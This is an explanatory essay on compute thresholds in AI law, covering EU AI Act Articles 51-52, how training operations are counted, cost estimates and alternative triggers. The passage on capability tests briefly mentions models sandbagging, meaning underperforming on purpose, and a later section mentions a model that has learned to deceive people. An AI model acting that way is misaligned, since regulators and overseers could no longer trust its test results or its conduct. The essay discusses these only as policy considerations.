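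The other way is to concede that the model is highly capable but argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission rejects the argument many companies would want to make first, that safeguards they have added or plan to add take the model outside the class. In its view the underlying risk remains, and safeguards are part of reducing it, which is one of the duties the provider is trying to avoid. The US definition ignored safeguards too. Under both laws, a developer who has made a powerful model much safer gets credit for this only after the model has been classified, if at all.

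The duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition, even while the Commission considers the provider's arguments, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it first sends the provider a draft decision and lets it respond. If the Commission accepts them, the additional duties end on the day the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, and the Commission can still classify the model later on other grounds.

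By early December 2026, no successful rebuttal appears to have become public. This is weak evidence that none has succeeded, because Article 52 does not require the Commission to announce one. The article does require it to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but the Commission does not appear to have published the list. With it, an outsider could at least notice if a model known to exceed 10^25 operations was missing.

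### Models below the threshold

The act also provides for models that the number misses. The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk on its own initiative, or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It has to take account of the seven criteria in Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* reproduces:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
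- the training compute, or an indication of it such as cost, time or energy;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- the results of capability tests, including how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which counts as high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it;
- the number of registered end users.

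The last two criteria concern a model's popularity rather than its ability. If 10,000 European businesses signed up to use a model below the threshold, the Commission could presume that it has a high impact on the market. That alone would not put the model in the class, because the Commission has to weigh the other criteria too, but a widely used model of middling ability could still be included. The US order had nothing comparable for individual models. Its reporting section could cover a dangerous model below 10^26 only if the Secretary of Commerce redefined the technical conditions.

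The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give reasons that have arisen since the decision. If a provider doesn't notify the Commission of a model when required, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the provider.

The Commission appears not to have publicly designated any models by early December 2026. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that an internal document listed the criteria for designating models among the rules the Commission had "de-prioritized" for the year. For now, classification depends almost entirely on the operation count, although the legislators meant it as one approximation among several.

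### Changing the number

Article 51 tasks the Commission with amending the thresholds when necessary so that they "reflect the state of the art". The Commission does this by delegated act, a kind of secondary law that it adopts on its own and that the European Parliament or the member states can block. The US order gave the Secretary of Commerce a similar task. The EU legislators and the US president both expected the number to go out of date.

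Calls to use the power began almost at once. In July 2025, independent experts who had helped draft the EU's code of practice for these models asked for a higher threshold, as MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025) reported. The law firm bulletin Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) listed a revision as tentatively scheduled for 2026. By April 2026, EU governments had also asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months.

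The legislators left the threshold and the other classification rules unchanged when they amended the act in 2026. Their amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems and gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. In the consolidated text of July 27, 2026, the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* still gives 10^25, and neither that article nor Article 52 is marked as amended.

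The word "exceptionally" fits the rebuttal less well as the threshold ages. Legislators wrote the rebuttal for the occasional model that used a great deal of compute but turned out unremarkable. If dozens of models exceed 10^25 and only a few are among the most advanced, most providers above the threshold could reasonably argue that they are the exception. The Commission would then have to raise the threshold, interpret "most advanced" broadly, or judge many rebuttals.

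### Which operations count

The US order required developers to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it had no rules for counting them and did not specify whether fine-tuning or the production of training data was included. Under the EU recital, the total covers everything "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material written by a model).

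A pre-training run of 9 × 10^24 operations followed by fine-tuning that uses another 14% is therefore above the threshold.

In its 2025 guidelines the European Commission adds detail on less obvious items. If a developer generates 100 samples of synthetic data and trains on the best ten, the operations for all 100 count, because the developer needed the other 90 to find the ten. If the developer builds on parameters from an existing model, the compute behind those parameters counts as well. The following do not:

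- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- evaluations and attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, which diagnose a model without improving it;
- experiments that only teach the researchers something, such as failed trials;
- training a separate model that scores answers during reinforcement learning;
- training the larger "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one's output.

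Leaving out evaluations is sensible, since a developer near the threshold would otherwise have a reason to test less. The exclusion for distillation is harder to defend if the purpose of the count is to estimate capability. Suppose a company has trained a parent model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and the parent uses 200 billion parameters for each token. The company has it write a trillion tokens of private training text. That takes only forward passes, at two operations per parameter and token:

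2 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

It then trains a model with 20 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, including that text:

6 × (2 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

The small model's total is 2.2 × 10^24 operations, less than a quarter of the threshold. The count excludes the 2 × 10^26 operations used to train its parent model, which contributed to the small model's abilities.

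Providers may choose how to estimate the total. They can use the formula based on parameters and tokens, or multiply the number of chips by the time in seconds, the rated speed and the share of that speed the chips achieve. For 10,000 H100s running for 60 days at 40% of their rated speed, this gives

10^4 × (5.18 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

The Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30%. For estimates between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 operations, the true total could therefore be on either side of the 10^25 threshold. A provider who estimates 8 × 10^24, for example, may have used as many as 1.04 × 10^25. This margin is wide for a legal threshold, but models trained with equal compute differ in ability by more than that.

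### Models that other companies modify

Many companies take a finished model and train it further for their own purposes. If each of them became the provider of a new model, thousands of small firms would have the same duties as an AI laboratory. The Commission therefore uses a relative threshold, under which a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute.

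With a fixed threshold, the same modification would have counted as major on a large model and minor on a small one, because training compute grows with the number of parameters. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, it uses a threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other.

If the original model has systemic risk and the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute, the modified model also falls under the presumption, and the company has to notify the Commission. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a third of which is about 1.3 × 10^25. A company could therefore modify it using 1.2 × 10^25 operations and stay below the threshold for modifications, even though a new model trained with that much compute would fall under the presumption. The Commission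 describes the one-third figure as indicative, so it could treat such a case differently. It also acknowledges that few modifications came near a third in 2025.

None of this applies to the original provider. If Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B further, the Commission would treat the result as the same model and add the new operations to the model's total.

### One model under both laws

The US order was in force when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, but its interim thresholds did not require a report on the model or on a cluster of 16,000 chips, the most Meta reported using. The model's training compute was well below 10^26 operations, and the lower biological threshold did not apply because Meta had trained the model on general text. The 16,000 H100 chips had a combined rated speed of about 1.6 × 10^19 operations per second, also well below the level at which owners had to report a cluster.

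The model was large enough to fit the order's definition, its training data was broad, and people could use it for almost anything. To meet the definition, it also had to perform well enough at dangerous tasks, either as released or after some modification. Meta published the parameters, so anyone with enough hardware could modify it. But because the model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the order's reporting rules didn't require Meta to tell the government whether it met this last condition.

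In the EU, a model like this is general-purpose because it generates text and its training compute is far above 10^23 FLOP. It also exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A company planning to train such a model in December 2026 and sell it in the EU would estimate the total before the run and notify the Commission within two weeks, reporting 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The heavier duties would apply unless the Commission accepted the company's counter-arguments.

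The duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission sent providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. But providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1, have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

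Meta would have a good case for a rebuttal by then. The Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, and a language model from July 2024 is far behind the best models of 2026. The high operation count would hurt Meta's case, but benchmark results should outweigh it. If the Commission agreed, Llama 3.1 405B would be an ordinary general-purpose model under the act. Meta would still have to provide the basic documentation, because its licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, and the Commission does not regard a licence with that condition as open-source.

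## Why regulators chose compute over other triggers

A government can't examine every AI model, so it needs an easily established fact for deciding which to examine first. It could use training compute, the model's test results, its number of users, its expected uses, or the developer's revenue or research budget. Heim and Koessler argue that compute is the best first filter but should be used for little else.

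### The case for compute

Regulators' most important premise is that compute at least roughly tracks risk. Scaling laws link compute to capability. A more capable model can do more damage because it gives more help to anyone who misuses it, and because its failures matter more when people rely on it for more things. But Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, and it has become cruder since they wrote.

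Some abilities appear abruptly as compute grows. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Early versions scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and scores rose well above chance only at about 2 × 10^22 training operations. Some researchers think such jumps come from tests that give no credit for nearly correct answers. Either way, regulators can't tell from an operation count which abilities a model has, but they can tell when a developer has gone beyond the range people have already studied.

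Compute is also easy to express as a number, and the unit doesn't go out of date, whereas a benchmark stops being useful once most models get top scores.

But a compute threshold needs rules for counting compute, and *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists cases that these rules must settle. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, so the rules must settle whether the repeated work counts twice. If a model keeps learning after release, all the compute its users consume might count as training. A large model might also discover a more efficient architecture, which its developer then uses to train a successor below the threshold. If US states settled such cases differently, a model could fall under the rules in one state and be exempt in another.

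*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could exploit loose rules, for example by not counting repeated or abandoned stretches of training. It also proposes counting the "teacher" models used in distillation.

Heim and Koessler would avoid many of these problems by counting only pre-training. They argue that scaling laws describe pre-training, that later training adds little compute (less true now than in 2024), and that so many companies fine-tune the same model that counting compute each time would be a burden. EU legislators chose to count fine-tuning anyway. A regulator can settle these disputes by publishing rules, as the Commission did, but nobody has comparable rules for measuring how capable a model is.

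Compute can also trigger rules earlier than test results can. Developers know roughly how many operations a large run will use before it starts, so the law can require precautions during training, such as protecting the model's parameters from theft. Tests can't be run until there is a model to test.

Outsiders can also check the compute count. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, and it can confirm this without seeing the customer's data or the model's architecture. Large-scale pre-training takes so many chips that, as Caputo (2025) notes, regulators can track them to see which companies are scaling up. Verification is harder if the developer owns its data centres, since no cloud company can then confirm the count.

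Heim and Koessler add that developers can't easily evade a compute threshold. A developer who uses less compute to stay below it will generally end up with a weaker, less worrying model. If the threshold were a benchmark score instead, the developer could train the model to do badly on that benchmark without losing the underlying skill. Better algorithms do let developers get the same capability from less compute. Heim and Koessler regard this as ordinary progress rather than evasion, but a regulator could still miss the resulting model.

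Their remaining premise is that a compute threshold spares small developers because compute costs money. How well it spares them depends on how much it costs to train a model that crosses the threshold.

### What it cost to reach each threshold

In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, converted both thresholds into dollars in March 2024. Clark assumed that a developer would rent Nvidia's H100 chips at $2 an hour and achieve 40% of a rated speed of about 2 × 10^15 operations per second. In an hour, each chip would then perform

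2 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 2.9 × 10^18 FLOP.

A training run of 10^26 operations would need about 34.7 million chip-hours, which would cost $69 million. Clark multiplied this cost by 1.5 to allow for bugs and failed attempts, which gave $104 million. A run of 10^25 operations would cost $7 million, or $10 million with the same allowance.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Clark used the H100's rated speed for 8-bit numbers, which is about twice its speed for the more precise 16-bit numbers many developers use. With 16-bit numbers, 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million before any allowance for failures, though the law would count the same number of operations. Clark estimated the cost at $119 million on Nvidia's older A100 chips. Heim and Koessler also arrived at $7 million and $70 million, using a rental price they called rather optimistic. Their figures leave out salaries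 and all experiments before the main run.

These sums show who could afford to cross each threshold in 2024. Clark thought that very few companies had spent $100 million on a single training run but that many, probably including the French company Mistral, had spent more than $10 million. Clark therefore predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies and systems than its legislators had expected. That prediction has held up fairly well, since by 2026 Bertuzzi expected tens of models to exceed the European threshold within months.

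Nobody had shown that a model becomes dangerous at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no machine-learning research had identified 10^26 as the point where catastrophic risk becomes likely. Supporters of that number mostly described it as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4.

Heim and Koessler describe the choice in similar terms. In mid-2024 the most advanced models had used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and by July no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26. A government could set its threshold above existing models, as the US did, if it thought they were safe enough but was unsure about the next ones. It could set the threshold at their level, as the EU did, if it thought they might already be showing warning signs. A threshold at 10^24 would have given a wide margin of safety but burdened many developers of harmless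 models. Each government thus set its threshold relative to the leading models of the time, according to how cautious it was.

The price of reaching a fixed threshold also falls. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. On that trend, the cost of 10^25 operations, which Clark estimated at $7–10 million, would fall to about $3–4 million by December 2026. California legislators anticipated this in 2024 when they amended SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to write safety plans for models above 10^26 operations. The amended bill covered a model only if its training compute also cost at least $100 million.

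Regulators have reason to raise a threshold as compute gets cheaper, since otherwise the rules reach smaller and smaller companies. They also have reason to lower it, because better algorithms make a model trained with 10^25 operations more capable than before. Heim and Koessler don't think anyone can say in advance which way a threshold should move. They mention that a law could instead tie its threshold to the largest existing model, for instance at a tenth of that model's compute, but this threshold would rise with the leading models however dangerous they became.

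### Scrutiny first, safeguards later

Heim and Koessler propose that, as a general rule, cruder proxies should trigger less burdensome and more provisional duties. Regulators can reasonably require a developer who exceeds a compute threshold to notify the authorities, test the model and assess its risks. The test results should then determine which safeguards the developer needs.

Heim and Koessler consider the US order consistent with this rule, since it required only reports. The EU act is a harder case because it requires developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations to reduce systemic risks and secure those models. They think the act can still follow the rule if the EU's code of practice, which fills in the details, varies the safeguards based on test results.

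They would also keep compute out of most other AI law. Small models can infringe copyright too, and whether a hiring tool discriminates depends largely on how employers use it. For comparison, they cite the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users there to assess the risks their services create.

### The alternatives on the same criteria

Heim and Koessler graded compute and several other metrics on the criteria they used to make their case. These are some of their grades:

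| Trigger | Tracks risk | Easy to measure | Hard to evade | Known before training | Checkable from outside | Rises with developer's costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High | High |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium | Medium to high |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium | Medium to high |
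| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium | Medium |
| Expected use | High for some risks, low for others | Medium | Medium | Sometimes | Medium | Medium |

The grades are the authors' judgements, and they call the ranking a first pass. Compute tracks risk less well than capability tests and risk estimates do, but it does at least as well as every alternative on the other criteria. Whether it is the best choice therefore depends on what the trigger is for. Someone deciding whether to allow a model's release would care most about tracking risk, and so would not choose compute.

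Heim and Koessler also considered "effective compute", which adjusts the operation count for improvements in algorithms. They advised regulators not to use it yet, because researchers had not agreed on which performance measure to base the adjustment on.

### Newsom's objection

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He said a key question was whether to regulate models according to the cost and number of computations, or to evaluate "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors" (quoted in *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer).

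Newsom's alternative comes closest to what Russell and others had asked for. Officials who evaluate a model's actual risks have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which would amount to setting a safety standard. But risk estimates are the hardest option to put into practice. Heim and Koessler explain that general-purpose AI could cause harm in an enormous number of ways and there is little historical data on such harm, so any estimate relies mostly on expert judgement. A risk estimate is also an odd trigger because producing one takes a lot of work, even before training, and regulators are supposed to use the trigger to decide which models deserve that work.

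Transformer replies that the two approaches belong to different stages. Regulators would use compute to choose which models to test for dangerous capabilities, and would restrict a model only if the tests gave them reason to. Without the first stage, every new model would need expensive tests, which would ruin many startups and produce thousands of evaluations of models nobody expected to be dangerous. If tests on one generation of large models found nothing alarming, regulators could raise the threshold for the next.

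This is a good answer to the claim that compute thresholds ignore actual risks, provided that a second stage exists and its tests are informative. It also depends on dangerous abilities appearing first in the models with the most training compute, which was a reasonable assumption in 2024. In case that assumption fails, Transformer suggests also covering models with capabilities similar to those above the threshold, though it calls this "a bit of a fudge". Applying such a clause would require testing models below the threshold to find out which are similar, so the startups would face some of the cost the filter was meant to spare them.

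Despite his earlier objection, Newsom signed a law in September 2025 that defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 operations.

### Capability tests and order 14409

A law could apply to any model that reaches a certain score on tests of dangerous abilities. Such a score is more closely related to harm than an operation count is, but Heim and Koessler list several problems with it. Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change a model's answers. It is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, because the testers may not have found how to bring it out. A company can choose tests that its model is likely to do badly on, and a model may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

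Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that if discovering a dangerous ability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for one. Governments currently learn most of what they know about these abilities from developers' own research, so such a trigger could leave them knowing less.

The US government adopted a capability trigger in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), doesn't mention training compute. It gives agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model".

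Developers can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Both steps are voluntary, and the order rules out using that section to create a licensing requirement.

The NSA's tests are better than ordinary capability tests on some of Heim and Koessler's criteria. Because the government runs them, it needn't trust a company's choice of tests, and a developer can't easily train a model to fail a test the developer hasn't seen. But the scope is narrow. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The order also doesn't specify which models developers should submit, so they need their own rough filter before the NSA can begin testing.

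The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order doesn't itself define "covered frontier model". It adds that dangerous models could escape review if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the problems. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House said it had finished the framework by the August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as a question without a public answer. Outsiders have no way to work out whether a model is covered, but they can estimate whether its training exceeded 10^25 operations if they know its size and how much data it was trained on.

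The NSA's threshold determines which models the government may see early. Like the earlier operation count, it isn't a safety standard. Order 14409 doesn't set out when a model is too dangerous to release, and it doesn't make release depend on what the government finds. The administration does have other powers. It required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service.

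### Users and uses

The number of users is easy to count and gives some indication of how many people an accident could affect. It is a much weaker guide to the dangers that most worried the regulators who chose compute thresholds, because thieves could steal a model before it had any users, and a terrorist group might need only one copy. Heim and Koessler therefore see user numbers as a possible supplement to compute, useful for catching widely used models after release. User numbers can't trigger scrutiny before training, and they don't show whether a model is safe.

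A trigger based on use would regulate AI where people apply it, for example in hiring or lending. This works reasonably well for harms that depend on the setting, but badly for a general-purpose model, whose developer can't foresee most of its uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some dangers originate in training. If a model has learned to deceive people, a company that uses it to process insurance claims can hardly be expected to detect that.

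Regulating use can also affect far more businesses than a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and users of AI systems to write risk plans and impact assessments whenever a system made decisions with a "material impact" on people's access to jobs, loans and other services. The bill exempted small businesses, as defined by the federal Small Business Administration, when they were users, but it would still have covered many ordinary companies. An employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. A system's use would have determined only who had to write an assessment, not what result was acceptable.

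### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball, who later joined the White House science office, and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan prefer a trigger based on a company's spending rather than on its models or their uses. In their paper, they suggest regulating any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and they say a law could instead count only spending on compute.

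They think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers, because their products change constantly and much of the risk lies in how the company operates. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because a drug doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory, but they supervise a bank as a whole because a safe financial product can become risky overnight if the bank's internal processes fail. At an AI developer, a spy might steal the secret of a better training method, or a disloyal employee might sabotage the monitoring of a model, and either could happen without involving any particular model above a threshold.

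Models can also be dangerous in combination. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable model that lacks sensitive knowledge of biology, and a much weaker model that has it. Regulating each model separately could miss what the two can do together. Supervising the company also avoids having to define when a modified model counts as a new one, the problem the Commission devised its one-third rule to address. Regulators could simply require a developer to disclose at regular intervals which new abilities it has found in any of its models.

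Heim and Koessler did not rate company spending, but it would do well on most of their criteria. Accountants can measure it, auditors can check it, and a company knows its planned budget before it trains anything. A high enough threshold would exempt every small developer. A company could try to divide its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and bank regulators have long experience with this tactic. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms.

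Company spending is a weaker indicator of danger. A company might spend $2 billion on mediocre models while a small laboratory trains a dangerous one for a few million. Transformer similarly argues that the money spent on a model is a worse guide to its performance than its training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their trigger would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to cheap models, and admit they have no very good answer for that case, but maintain that the leading companies would still need special supervision.

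Their trigger does not define safety, and they deliberately leave open what it should lead to. The duties could range from publishing information to constant inspection, as at nuclear power plants. They also doubt that a pass mark for models is the right goal, writing that there is "no such thing as a safe model per se". If safety depends on how a company monitors and protects its systems, a model that passed a test in March could be unsafe in June without any change to its parameters. A useful standard would then have to cover the company's conduct as well as the model, much as the Seveso directive requires chemical plants to be run with adequate safety.

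### Anthropic's proposal and Sacks's objection

Later proposals often combine compute and financial triggers. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for federal legislation that would place special obligations only on developers that build models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. California already uses a similar combination of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. The draft federal Great American AI Act also includes a revenue threshold, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

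Anthropic says a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later, since dangerous models may come to need less compute. It also wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year. The thresholds only determine which developers are covered. A separate option in the framework would let the agency act if an assessment found that a developer's models posed "a significant risk of catastrophic harm" despite their safeguards. This comes closer to a safety standard, but the framework doesn't define how large a risk must be to count as significant.

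David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, objected to the number. He still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers in July, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). In October he attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. He said some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

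Sacks returned to the subject on November 30, arguing that 10^25 operations is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 used to train the leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Smaller developers would therefore have to follow rules meant for much more advanced systems. Compliance has fixed costs that large companies could absorb more easily, which would give them an advantage.

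The objection would be strong against a threshold of 10^25 operations on its own, because many startups can reach it if doing so costs only a few million dollars. But it mostly doesn't apply to the framework Anthropic published in June. A startup that trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, earned $50 million and spent $200 million on research would be exempt, because it would meet only the compute condition. However, Sacks was criticising a bill, and its terms may differ from the framework's.

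Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had answered a similar charge in August. He says in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) that the company tries to make proposals that slow frontier developers and favour smaller competitors, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain level of revenue or spending. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the outcome, but anyone can check the exemption in the text of its framework.

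With the revenue and spending conditions in place, the operation count matters much less in determining which companies are covered. Any developer that spends $1 billion a year on AI research can easily afford a training run of 10^25 operations, so the count mainly excludes large companies that don't train big models of their own. Raising the threshold to 10^27, the level Sacks associates with the frontier, would exempt few startups beyond those already exempt under the other conditions. But it could exempt a large developer that had learned to build dangerous models with less compute.

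## Whether training compute tracks danger

A compute threshold is a useful filter only if models trained with more compute tend to be more dangerous. For that to be true, more training compute has to produce more capable models, and more capable models have to be able to do more harm. Researchers have plenty of evidence about the first condition, mostly from benchmarks, and much less about the second.

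### Large models that lost to small ones

The best-known critique of compute thresholds came from Sara Hooker, then head of the research laboratory at Cohere, a Canadian company that develops language models. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She argued that lawmakers who rely on thresholds overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will emerge at which scale. Cohere summarised the argument for policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). The company had a commercial interest in the outcome, but much of its evidence is public.

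Some of that evidence comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of models whose parameters anyone can download. Models with fewer than 13 billion parameters often matched or beat much larger ones. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, did worse than Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion. BLOOM, with 176 billion, did worse than Cohere's own Aya 23 8B.

These comparisons are between model sizes, whereas the laws count operations. The 6ND formula converts one into the other:

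| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10^23 |

Falcon is a real counterexample, since Llama 3 8B outperformed it with about a fifth of the training compute. BLOOM is a weaker one. It has 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B but took only about half the compute to train, so a scaling law gives no reason to expect it to do better. These cases show that training compute is a poor way to rank models when it differs by a factor of five. But all three models are below the European threshold of 10^25 operations, so they don't show that models below it matched the best ones above it in 2024.

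Cohere also lists reasons why a model's capability doesn't depend only on training compute. Developers can improve a model by removing duplicates and poor material from its training text, which takes little compute. New architectures, such as the transformer introduced in 2017 and used in today's language models, have brought large advances. Researchers have deleted a large share of a trained model's parameters without hurting its performance, which suggests that some of the training was wasted. On a few tasks, larger models do worse than smaller ones.

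Cohere recommended that policymakers supplement or replace compute with other ways of selecting models, let thresholds change over time, and define precisely which operations count. The European Commission provided such a definition in 2025. Cohere also complained that no existing model was likely to meet the thresholds. That was true of the American threshold in July 2024, but Llama 3.1 405B, released that month, exceeded the European one.

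### What the operation count leaves out

Hooker's examples come mostly from a period when pre-training used nearly all the compute. Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's AI policy staff estimated in 2025 that pre-training had accounted for 90–99% of compute when the EU was drafting its act. Developers have since adopted several methods that improve a model while adding little or nothing to its official compute total.

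Reasoning training counts toward the total, but it can improve a model by more than its share of the compute would suggest. The model learns to write out long chains of working before it answers, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to produce chains that lead to correct answers. This works especially well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on it. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on a set of competition mathematics problems. Epoch AI guessed that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Part of the gain came from o1's longer thinking time.

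A legal total gives every operation the same weight. If a developer pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and uses another 10% for reasoning training, the total is 9.9 × 10^24, which is still below the European threshold even though the model may have improved as much as o1 did. Similarly, R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, went from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition after reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

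In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the probabilities a large "teacher" model assigns to all the possible next tokens in a text. The student learns more from each token than it would in ordinary pre-training, which shows only the token that came next, because it also sees which alternatives were nearly right. DistilBERT, an early example from 2019, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. Meta used distillation for the smaller Llama 4 models, with the much larger Behemoth as the teacher.

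The EU's compute count for a distilled model excludes the training of its teacher, so a student model can stay under 10^25 FLOP and be nearly as capable as a teacher above that threshold. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick, notes that the EU could still classify such a student by its measured capabilities. The Commission has apparently not yet used this power.

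Synthetic data also transfers ability from one model to another, but through finished text instead of probabilities. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, generating the data took compute equal to about a quarter of the pre-training budget, and the stronger GPT-4o did much of the writing. The EU counts most of the compute used to generate synthetic data, but models now do more than write training text. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, used them to build practice environments for Kimi K2, including the tools, tasks and grading criteria. Writing a good set of tasks may take little compute but still determine much of what the next model learns.

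A reward model grades another model's answers during reinforcement learning. If it can't distinguish sound proofs from plausible but flawed ones, the model being trained learns to write proofs that only look sound. Training a good reward model can require millions of sample answers, yet the Commission doesn't count that training toward the compute total. OpenAI's researchers partly credited reward models for their system's gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

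A regulator could add all these operations to the count, but the threshold would then catch models too weak to be of any concern. If a student inherited its teacher's full training compute, every small student of a large model would exceed the threshold. A better count would weight each kind of compute by how much it contributes to capability. Epoch AI points out that nobody knows those weights, and that the methods interact, since reasoning training works better on a strong pre-trained model with a good grader.

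### Compute spent on answering

Even a perfect count of training operations would leave out what happens after release, including inference compute, the computation a finished model uses to answer or act. A model produces one token at a time and performs about two operations per parameter for each token, so a longer chain of reasoning uses more compute.

Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. By the 6ND formula its training compute is 9 × 10^24, just below the European threshold. An answer of 1,000 tokens uses

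2 × 10^11 × 10^3 = 2 × 10^14 FLOP.

Suppose a user instead has the model attempt a hard problem a thousand times, with 10,000 tokens per attempt, and keeps the best answer. That uses 2 × 10^18 operations, which is 10,000 times as many as the short answer but still less than a four-millionth of the training compute.

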